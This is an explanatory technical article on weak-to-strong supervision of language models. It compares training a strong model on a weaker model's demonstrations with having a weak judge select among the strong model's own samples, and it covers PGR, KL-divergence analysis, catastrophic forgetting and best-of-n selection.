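# Selecting a strong model's own samples with a weak judge versus training it on weak demonstrations

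## What are the two ways to use a weak supervisor of a stronger text generator?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable language model on signals from a supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, that is worse at the task than the model itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the case that motivates much of the work, in which a future assistant writes a million lines of complicated code and the people who asked for it cannot tell whether it does what they wanted or is safe to run. Their opinion of the code still has some value, and nobody has a better one, so the practical question is what form to collect it in.

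A weak supervisor can write answers that the developer trains the strong model to imitate, or it can indicate which of the strong model's own answers it prefers. Chat models are usually trained both ways. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) describes the standard sequence, in which people first write example answers for the model to learn from and then compare pairs of answers the model has produced. The developer trains the model on those preferences. As long as the people are better at the task than the model, the mix of the two methods is largely a matter of cost. Once they are worse, it matters much more who wrote the text the model learns from.

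### Terms

Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution p(y | x) over answers y. It produces an answer by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *weak model* is the supervisor, and the *strong model* is the more capable model it supervises. Experimenters mostly measure capability by size, so a model with one billion parameters might supervise one with thirteen billion. The weak model often stands in for a human.

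A *demonstration* is a complete answer to a prompt, written by the supervisor for the strong model to imitate. The usual training method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which adjusts the model's parameters to lower the following quantity, averaged over all the demonstrations:

−log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum concerns one token, so training makes every token of the demonstration more probable given the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the answer is right. If the weak model writes that 7 × 8 = 54, SFT raises the probability of "54" just as it would have raised that of "56". Training the strong model on the weak model's demonstrations is the *imitation route*. (In practice strong models copy some of their supervisors' errors and escape others.)

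A *weak judge* is a weak model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects answers it did not write. In the *selection route*, the strong model writes several answers to a prompt and the weak judge chooses among them. The developer can give the chosen answer directly to the user or use the judge's choices to train the strong model further.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and for a text generator the action is an answer. The *reference policy* is the model's distribution over answers before the training step under discussion. Data are *on-policy* when the answers come from the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise, so weak demonstrations are off-policy for the strong model. *Allspark* (2026), a survey of weak-to-strong methods, notes that SFT can update a strong model without sampling from it. But SFT can also train the strong model on its own samples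 that a judge has accepted, in which case it belongs to the selection route. The two routes differ in where the answers come from, though they may use the same loss function.

### Why the choice hardly arises in classification

When a task has a short, fixed list of possible answers, giving an answer and judging one are nearly the same, and a supervisor will tend to make the same mistakes at both. If the task is to say "yes" or "no" to whether a film review is favourable, a judge that rejects "yes" has answered "no". With twenty labels, the judge can answer by scoring all twenty and taking the top one. Similarly, a supervisor that has its own answer can judge a proposed label by checking whether the two match.

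Neither conversion works for free text. An answer of 200 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10⁹⁴⁰ forms, so no judge can find a good one by scoring them all. Some model or person has to propose candidates, and the proposer's skill then matters separately from the judge's. A supervisor that has written one essay also can't conclude that another is bad because it is different. Some tasks lie in between. On a school mathematics problem, a weak model can work out the number itself and accept only solutions that end in the same number. This judge is still relying on its own answer, so any error in that answer carries over to its judgments.

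The difference between judging and demonstrating is easiest to see when the supervisor cannot perform the task at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picked the better clip in each pair. The system learned a scoring function from these choices and trained the robot to raise its score. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a backflip, though none of the raters could have specified the forces on the joints.

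Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, made this idea an explicit assumption that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They leave "easier" fairly open, so it could mean less labour, fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of difficulty in complexity theory. They make an exception for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, but say the assumption applies again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one. Whether the assumption holds when weak models judge stronger ones has to be measured.

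### Mimicry and approval

The contrast is older than chat models. Paul Christiano discussed it in the mid-2010s in a series of essays on AI control. One of them, *Against mimicry*, which is copied on the website Arbital, is about the "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. The copycat is appealing as a safe design because it should never come up with a scheme that its user would not. Christiano objected that imitation can go wrong when the agent cannot match its user exactly. For example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By several natural measures of similarity, including KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), the robot's best imitation is to fail every time. Everyone would rather it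 stacked the blocks slowly, but the person never demonstrates that. Christiano's fallback was to have the agent maximise something, such as a rater's score for its actions.

The agent in Arbital's copy of *Approval directed agents* takes whichever action it expects its overseer would rate highest after long consideration. Christiano conceded that the less able of the two then limits the quality of the agent's decisions, since an action has to look good to both. He still saw advantages in having the overseer rate actions instead of choosing them. The overseer can spend far longer on a decision than would be practical if he had to make it himself, with computers, assistants and hindsight to help, and he can rate small steps, such as which line a chess program explores next. Arbital's copy of *Learn policies or goals?* addresses the objection that such an agent will never decide better than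 its overseer judges. Christiano's answer was to let the overseer judge together with another AI system, provided the pair is smart enough to evaluate the action. In Arbital's copy of *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he matches approval with weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and mimicry with very powerful ones, which can imitate the user successfully. He therefore had some reservations from the start about pairing a strong text generator with a weak judge.

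### The 2023 experiment and its measure

These essays had no experiment attached. The setup that most later work uses dates from 2023, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed replacing the weak human with a weak model, so that the true answers are available for scoring. They proceed in three steps:

1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true answers. This is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on a fresh set of examples become the "weak labels".
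2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tune the same large model on true labels instead. Its score is the "strong ceiling", an estimate of what the large model can do when it applies everything it knows.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) places the student between its supervisor and the ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

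If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 72%, then PGR = (72 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.4. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

PGR gives the student credit for ability it had before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) still uses the 2023 setup but reports a figure called recovery, which measures improvement from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's. In one of its question-answering experiments, the weak model scored 43.1%. The larger student scored 65.1% before training, 69.3% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and 73.8% after training on true labels. Recovery is (69.3 − 65.1) / (73.8 − 65.1), or 48%. The PGR formula gives 85% for the same scores, and would have given 72% even if training had changed nothing. Recovery and PGR figures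 are not comparable, although both names suggest a share of a gap.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their setup may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably represent human behavior very well, so it could be easier for them to imitate a human supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes, than it is for today's large models to imitate small ones. The large model's pretraining text also already contains human-level work on the tasks, which may make its ability artificially easy to draw out.

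For the choice between writing and judging, the more important limit of the 2023 study is that its results are mainly about learning from weak labels and give little evidence about long answers. All 22 of its language datasets were framed as two-way classification, where writing an answer and judging one are nearly the same. Another task, predicting which of two chat responses people prefer, trained the strong model as a judge, but the study did not use that judge to train a text generator. Burns and colleagues call the remaining task, chess puzzles, generative, but each answer is a single move.

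Ye and colleagues applied the setup to text generation, using mathematics problems, database queries and instruction-following as tasks. Both kinds of supervision come from copies of one small pretrained model. One copy, the writer, is fine-tuned on true answers and produces the demonstrations. The other, the judge, has an output layer that gives a verdict instead of text, and it learns to pick the better of two answers. Each of its training pairs contains a true answer and a worse one from a half-trained version of the writer. Because the writer and the judge start with the same ability, comparing their contributions is more informative than comparing those of two unrelated models.

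### Where the two routes sit

Two questions sort the basic methods: who writes the candidate answers, and who selects among them.

| | Nobody selects | The weak judge selects |
|---|---|---|
| **The weak model writes** | Imitation route: SFT on all the weak demonstrations | Filtered imitation: SFT on those weak demonstrations that pass a check |
| **The strong model writes** | No weak supervision: the strong model as it stands | Selection route: the judge picks from the strong model's samples, for use or for training |

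The lower left cell is the baseline that any weak supervision ought to beat, and comparisons that omit it are hard to interpret. The method of Uzunoğlu and colleagues belongs in the upper right cell. They filter demonstrations with a small network, trained on labelled data from a related benchmark, that estimates from the weak model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. This kind of filtering can discard many wrong demonstrations, but the weak model still wrote all the answers that remain. Some methods combine elements of both rows. In the label refinement that Ye and colleagues propose, the judge compares a weak demonstration with an alternative from the strong model, and the winner goes into the training set.

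### A running example

This example uses invented numbers to compare the two routes. On a set of problems whose answers are either right or wrong, the strong model gets 60% of its samples right, and the weak model gets 40% of its own answers right. When the weak model judges the strong model's samples, it accepts 80% of the right answers (its *true acceptance rate*) and 40% of the wrong ones (its *false acceptance rate*).

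This mediocre judge rejects one in five right answers and accepts two in five wrong ones, so it is twice as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. The two acceptance rates are separate assumptions that do not follow from the weak model's 40% score as a writer. The 60% is for the strong model as it stands (the reference policy) and is not a ceiling in the sense of the 2023 experiment.

To simplify the arithmetic, the example also assumes that all the rates are the same for every problem and that the judge's errors on different samples are independent. Both assumptions are optimistic, because real problems differ in difficulty and a judge that accepts a particular mistake once will probably accept it again.

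With imitation, the developer trains the strong model, which is right 60% of the time, on answers that are right 40% of the time. With selection, the strong model generates its own answers, 60% of which are right, and the developer uses the ones the judge accepts.

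## What does a strong model learn, and lose, from weak demonstrations?

In experiments, strong models have often outperformed the weak models whose demonstrations they were trained on. Intuition and the mathematics of SFT both predict that imitation will make the strong model in the running example worse, so the loss function can't fully explain what these models learn.

### The imitation objective

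Let w(y | x) be the weak model's distribution over answers to a prompt x, and let p(y | x) be that of the student, meaning the strong model during training. The demonstrations come from w. Averaged over everything the weak model might write, the SFT loss on the prompt is therefore

L(p) = −Σ w(y | x) log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Adding and subtracting Σ w log w splits this into two parts:

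L(p) = −Σ w log w + Σ w log (w / p) = H(w) + KL(w ‖ p)

H(w) is the entropy of the weak model's answers, a measure of how much they vary. Training cannot change it because it does not depend on p. The KL divergence is zero when p equals w and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the student gives each answer, including wrong answers, as often as the weak model does.

Suppose the weak model answers "7 × 8 = ?" with "56" 40% of the time and "54" 60% of the time, while the strong model starts out answering "56" 60% of the time and "54" 40% of the time. The strong model's loss on the weak model's answers is 0.75 (using natural logarithms). That loss would fall to 0.67 if the strong model copied the weak model perfectly, and rise to 1.42 if it became right 90% of the time. SFT therefore pushes the strong model towards "54" until it is right only 40% of the time. In the running example,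 a perfect fit on every problem also takes the strong model from 60% to 40%.

The result also holds for long answers, because the KL divergence between two distributions over answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, given the preceding text. During training, though, the weak model writes all of the preceding text, so the student learns to continue the weak model's answers but doesn't practice continuing its own.

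Fitting the weak model's demonstrations perfectly would require unlimited demonstrations, a student flexible enough to reproduce all of the weak model's behavior, and training until the loss stops falling. Burns and colleagues expected a PGR of zero under these conditions. In practice, they had finite data and made only a few passes over it, as developers usually do, which leaves room for the student to outperform the weak model.

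### How a student can beat its teacher

A strong model trained on weak demonstrations can avoid some of the weak model's errors. For example, a weak model might mislabel 30% of film reviews at random, so that nothing in a review helps predict whether its label is wrong. The best-fitting student says "favourable" with probability 70% for every favourable review and 30% for every unfavourable one. These probabilities match the weak model's label frequencies, but if the student always gives its more probable answer, it labels every review correctly.

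Suppose instead that the weak model mislabels every sarcastic review, and that 30% of the reviews are sarcastic. The student can recognise sarcasm, so by fitting the labels it learns to get those reviews wrong with full confidence. Both weak models are right 70% of the time, but only the one with random errors gives good training labels.

Something similar can happen with text. If a weak model's wrong answers to a problem are scattered over many numbers, the right number can be its most common answer even though it comes up only 40% of the time. A student that copied this distribution and always gave its most probable answer would be right. In the multiplication example the wrong answers all agree, so a student that did the same would always say "54".

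Burns and colleagues used a set of science questions to test how different kinds of label error affect a student. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. Each weak supervisor used only some of the features, while the student used those and more, so it could in principle reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly. Students trained on the supervisors' labels hardly improved on them. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels to make new sets as accurate as the supervisors' labels, and students trained on these did substantially better than their labels. When the researchers added random flips to the labels of a classifier with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that classifier's accuracy, removing the random errors but keeping the classifier's own mistakes.

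Real weak models mostly err for a reason, such as a misleading word or a missing fact, so many of their errors resemble the sarcasm case. A student can still improve on such a teacher if it is unable to fit the errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for models that predict a number. In their setup, training adjusts only a function that sits on top of the student's pretrained representation, such as its last linear layer. The available functions form a convex set, which means that any weighted average of two of them is also available, and one of them gives the true answers. The student picks the function closest to the weak labels. It then satisfies

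E[(student − truth)²] ≤ E[(weak − truth)²] − E[(student − weak)²]

The student's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the mean squared difference between the trained student and the weak labels. If the weak labels have a mean squared error of 0.10 and the trained student differs from them by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof uses the fact that the student is the point in the convex set nearest to the weak labels, and the truth is also in the set. The lines from the student to the truth and to the weak labels therefore meet at a right angle or wider. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

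A student flexible enough to match the weak labels exactly is not guaranteed to improve on them, which agrees with the analysis of the SFT loss. The theorem covers only the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, so disagreement is not valuable in itself. Charikar and colleagues extended the result to finite data and to students that can only approximate the truth, with some extra error terms. A text generator fine-tuned in all its layers fits the assumptions badly, because it can learn a much wider range of functions and they don't form a convex set.

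Stopping early helps too, because students tend to learn the task before they learn the errors. Burns and colleagues trained large students to predict which chat responses people prefer, using labels from much weaker models. The students' accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell, well before they had seen every example once. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and by 15 on the language tasks. But finding that point requires true labels, which a developer relying on weak supervision doesn't have. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop captured only about 5 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

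A student can also draw on its pretraining. Its answers to prompts outside the training set depend on how it generalises. The demonstrations may do little more than show it which task to do and what form an answer should take, while the content comes from what it already knows. Burns and colleagues hoped for this, because a weak supervisor would then not need to teach any new abilities. They had some evidence that their largest models already had the knowledge, since on many of the language tasks these models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on true labels. This explanation only works for tasks the strong model can already do.

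### Copied mistakes in the 2023 study

Burns and colleagues also measured how much their student models copied their weak supervisors. The largest student was the original GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on them.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the student and supervisor were closer in size. For a given chess supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR. On predicting chat preferences, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

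The researchers measured copying by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer to a test question. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%.

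Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong, even though they had more capacity to fit its mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. They also discouraged copying by adding a term to the loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes.

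It would be risky to count on larger models copying less, because the students tested in 2023 owed much of their success to being poor at imitating their supervisors. The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's opinion to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could reproduce the weak labels just by reading them. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, it reached only 0.05, compared with about 0.8 with the same term on the original tasks.

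### Covering the weak model's answers or concentrating on some of them

KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the two models gives a different training objective. SFT minimises the *forward* KL divergence, KL(w ‖ p). The *reverse* KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ w) = Σ p(y | x) log (p(y | x) / w(y | x))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference between forward and reverse KL by where the samples come from. Forward KL averages over the answers of the model to be matched, here the weak one. It heavily penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the weak model often writes, so the student has to cover all of those answers. Reverse KL averages over the student's own answers. It penalises the student for writing things the weak model rarely would, but the student can leave out some of the weak model's answers with little penalty.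 Both are zero only when p equals w, so the choice between them matters only when the fit is imperfect.

For example, suppose a weak model answers "56" 60% of the time, "54" 39.9% of the time and "55" 0.1% of the time. The student can learn only to give the three answers equally often, or to answer "56" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Forward KL is 0.42 for the even spread and 1.17 for the concentrated student, so SFT would select the even spread, which gives "55" a third of the time. Reverse KL is 1.68 for the even spread and 0.47 for the concentrated student, so minimising it would select the concentrated student. If the weak model had answered "54" most often, minimising reverse KL would have selected a student that was nearly always wrong.

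Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argued that reverse KL suits weak supervision because a weak model's less probable answers are often noise. Under assumptions much like those of Charikar and colleagues, they proved that a classifier trained with reverse KL satisfies

KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ weak) − KL(student ‖ weak)

Here too the student beats its teacher by at least their remaining disagreement.

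In tests of the idea, small GPT-2 models supervised larger ones in judging which of two chat responses was better. Students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than those trained with forward KL in all 12 comparisons. But with the newer and larger Qwen2.5 models, the improvement was only 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points, on accuracies of about 95%.

The choice between forward and reverse KL made more difference when the weak labels were corrupted by swapping the better and worse responses. With the smallest GPT-2 model supervising the next size up and 30% of the labels swapped, accuracy was 81.7% with forward KL and 90.0% with reverse KL. With half of the labels swapped, forward KL did better, at 54.0% to 45.4%. These were single runs, and the gap at 30% was under one point for a larger student. Still, the reversal makes sense, because reverse KL concentrates on the likelier label, and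 that stops helping when the label is as likely to be wrong as right. The experiments all had two possible answers, which leaves a student very little to omit, so the results can't show whether reverse KL would help a student write better long answers.

With text, minimising reverse KL would mean sampling answers from the strong model and scoring each one by its probability under the weak model. This would be closer to selection than to imitation, because the strong model would write the answers. But the score would reflect only how likely the weak model was to write the same answer, so a good answer that the weak model could never have produced might score poorly.

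### What the model forgets

SFT can also damage abilities unrelated to the demonstrations, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The main experiments on this compare SFT on another model's answers with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on its own samples and a checker rewards the correct ones. The other model was usually stronger than the student, and the experimenters kept only its correct answers. The results are therefore evidence about the effect of training on another model's text, but they don't measure how much damage a weak model's errors would add.

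Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used RL and SFT to train a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. The mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek R1 and the science ones from GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, but SFT lowered them. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the benchmarks. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on the science questions.

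The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this quantity alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment where a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. There, any digit of the right parity counted as correct. SFT on arbitrary correct labels, such as "0" for every even digit, caused more forgetting than RL did. But when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output, SFT caused less forgetting than RL. Evidently, even a correct demonstration can cause forgetting if it is far from how the student would have answered.

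Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the language model only on its own correct samples, drawing new ones as training went on. This is SFT with a judge that never makes a mistake, and it preserved earlier abilities about as well as full RL. To help explain this, they proved that, of all distributions containing only accepted answers, the closest to the model in KL divergence comes from sampling the model and discarding the rejected answers. This leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted answers unchanged. The proof holds for any accept-or-reject rule, so with a weak judge it guarantees closeness to the strong model but not correctness.

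Drawing new samples turns out to matter. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. Their outside demonstrations came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tried SFT on correct samples that the student itself had written before training began. For the two smallest students, this is how many percentage points they lost, on average, on the tasks they had not trained on:

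| Student and trained task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | SFT on own samples, drawn once | RL on fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

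The average loss was 21 points with outside answers, 17 with the student's old samples and about half a point with RL. In three of the six cases, the student's old samples caused a larger loss than outside answers did. When Chen and colleagues instead drew new samples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached about the same accuracy on the new task as with outside answers, or higher, with little or no forgetting.

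This is consistent with the proof in *RL's Razor*, because the proof is about the distribution that the examples come from, and a student that overfits a fixed set of its own samples can drift a long way from that distribution. After training on instruction following, the smallest Llama model's KL divergence from its starting point was 61 with outside answers, 52 with its own old samples and 2.6 with RL. Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence predicted forgetting less well than Shenfeld and colleagues had found, with a correlation of 0.52 between the two.

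Some of the losses were large. After training on the 70B model's answers, the 8B Llama model gained 11 points on general knowledge but lost an average of 39 points on the other tasks. With RL it gained 15 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. In a test of general chat, the same model won 42% of its comparisons with GPT-4 before training on the arithmetic puzzle, none after SFT on the puzzle, and 42% after RL.

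Chen and colleagues used a simulation to examine whether forward KL's tendency to cover everything protects old abilities. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell-shaped curves. When the student was a single curve, it forgot slightly less with forward KL, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.70 with reverse KL. They then gave the student two curves, which they considered more like a real language model. Forward KL moved probability from the old curve to cover the new target, and the student lost 0.12 of the overlap. Reverse KL moved the new curve towards the target and left the old one mostly unchanged, but the student also began to forget when they placed the target far enough away.

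Researchers still disagree about how much of the forgetting comes from training on someone else's answers. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that most comparisons of SFT and RL change several things at once. Its experiments, which used strong teachers and weaker students, separately varied the source of the samples, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each training step). The learning rate governed forgetting, and the source of the samples was not necessarily central. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) summarizes other work that also found smaller steps help. Chen and colleagues saw this too, but their students then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. A developer can therefore reduce the damage from outside demonstrations by lowering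 the learning rate, but the model may then learn less from them.

Training on weak demonstrations may cause forgetting partly because the strong model learns their style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that produces one token, and shows that SFT can disrupt its earlier predictions even when every demonstration is correct, because the classifier also fits stylistic preferences specific to the new task. RL avoids this interference in the idealised version of the model. If SFT has the same effect in models that generate full text, filtering out a weak author's wrong answers would not be enough to prevent forgetting, since the correct answers also carry the author's style.

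There is a mathematical limit on forgetting, but it depends on what the model does with prompts from the old tasks. For scores between 0 and 1, *TMS* (2026) proves that

|change in average score| ≤ E[√(2 KL(trained ‖ original))]

where the average is over prompts from the task that the model might forget. A divergence of 0.02 on every such prompt, for example, limits the change to 0.2. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that the usual penalty in RL, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the new task, prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are sufficiently like the old ones. So a developer who fine-tunes on weak demonstrations of, say, database queries cannot tell from the queries alone whether the model still writes good essays.

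## What does a weak judge change when it selects among the strong model's samples?

How much a weak judge helps depends on what share of the strong model's samples are right, how often the judge accepts right samples, and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### The filtering rule

Let p be the share of samples that are right, t the judge's true acceptance rate and f its false acceptance rate. A sample is right and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

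pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by t/f, from p / (1 − p) to pt / ((1 − p)f).

In the running example, 60 of every 100 samples are right. The judge accepts 48 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 75% of the 64 accepted answers are right. The odds that an answer is right double from 1.5 to 3 because the judge accepts right answers at twice the rate of wrong ones (t/f = 0.8/0.4). The strong model has to generate about 1.6 samples for each one the judge accepts.

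The weak model's own score of 40% doesn't appear in the rule. The judge doesn't need to solve the problem, as long as it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A pupil who can't factor 8,633 can still multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer. Few tasks have such a clean check, but a judge can also get t above f by noticing a wrong unit or two paragraphs that contradict each other.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to t/f. In the running example, a judge that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 60% of the time but doesn't improve the odds that an accepted answer is right. If the strong model were right 90% of the time, a judge that accepted 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would triple those odds, even though it would give the correct verdict on only 36% of samples. In a robotics paper, *Learn from What We HAVE*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) proved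 that choosing among two or more samples with any judge above 50% accuracy beats taking a single sample. They could state this in terms of accuracy because they assumed the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

The 75% is the accuracy of the whole pool of accepted answers, which can differ from the average accuracy per problem. Suppose the strong model gets 90% of its samples right on half of the problems and 30% on the other half. Its average is still 60%, and the accepted pool is still 75% right. But 59% of the pool now comes from the easier problems, and a user who takes one accepted answer per problem gets a right one only 70% of the time. A training set made from the whole pool therefore favors problems the strong model could already solve, unless the developer keeps the same number of answers for every problem.

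### Asking for a second opinion

A deterministic judge will accept the same answers if it sees them again, so a second pass adds nothing. A second judge with the same rates and independent errors doubles the odds that an accepted answer is right again, to 6 to 1, so about 86% of the answers that both judges accept are right. The strong model then has to write about 2.2 samples per accepted answer.

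Judges' errors are rarely independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had written to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the right answers (t) and 51% of the wrong ones (f). A majority vote over nine such picks accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers had fooled at least six of the eight judges, and voting made those answers more likely to be accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised that of right ones. This added 4.8 percentage points to the final accuracy when the judges had 64 samples to choose from. With many samples, extra votes help on a given problem when they raise t/f.

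### The break-even with imitation

Suppose that training on weak demonstrations produces a student that is right a share q of the time. Selection gives better answers than this student when

t/f > [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

In the running example, a student that copies the weak model exactly has q = 0.4. Its odds of being right are 0.67, compared with 1.5 for the strong model's samples, so selection is more accurate whenever t/f exceeds about 0.44. If the student avoids most of the weak model's errors and reaches 55% accuracy, selection is more accurate only when t/f exceeds about 0.81.

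Both thresholds are below 1, so even a judge with a slight preference for wrong answers would do better than imitation. Using the strong model with no supervision would be better still, so a judge is worth having only if t/f is above 1. The threshold for beating imitation rises above 1 if the student outperforms the original strong model, which can happen when demonstrations draw out ability that the model wasn't using. Selection needs t/f of about 1.56 to match a student at 70%, and the judge in the running example would tie with a student at 75%.

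The calculation assumes that rates are uniform, as in the running example, and that the strong model keeps sampling until the judge accepts an answer. It compares the student's answers with the accepted answers, but a model trained on the accepted answers could give better or worse ones.

### Best-of-n and coverage

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts, and developers usually use these scores for best-of-n. The strong model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if the strong model writes it, and the chance of that in n attempts is at most n times its chance in one. Best-of-n therefore can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before, whatever the judge prefers.

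Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out the exact distribution of the winning answer and proved that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and at n = 256 it is only about 4.5. The expression can be far higher than the true divergence when the model has few distinct answers, though earlier papers treated it as exact. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

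Best-of-n can make a wrong answer up to n times as likely, just as it can a right one. If the strong model writes a particular wrong answer once in a thousand samples and the judge scores it above everything else, best-of-n returns it 1.6% of the time at n = 16 and 63% of the time at n = 1,000. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The other part comes from the judge's errors and grows with the square root of n, so too many samples can cause overoptimisation.

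Coverage, the chance that at least one of the n samples is right, limits the accuracy of any method of choosing among them. If the samples are independent, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In the running example, four samples include a right answer 97% of the time. But if the developer returns a random accepted answer, or a random sample when the judge rejects all four, the result is right only 74% of the time. With more samples, coverage approaches 100% but final accuracy levels off at 75%, a limit Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit when the judge was a set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the outputs. For many of the weaker models they tested, even unlimited attempts at passing the tests could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

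A judge that gives fine-grained scores is limited instead by how often its highest-scoring answers are right, which can be more or less often than for all the answers it would accept. In Iyengar's data, picking the answer scored highest by an ensemble of judges and reward models (networks trained to score answers) gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, versus about 81% for accept-or-reject selection. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43%, worse than using a single verdict from one judge.

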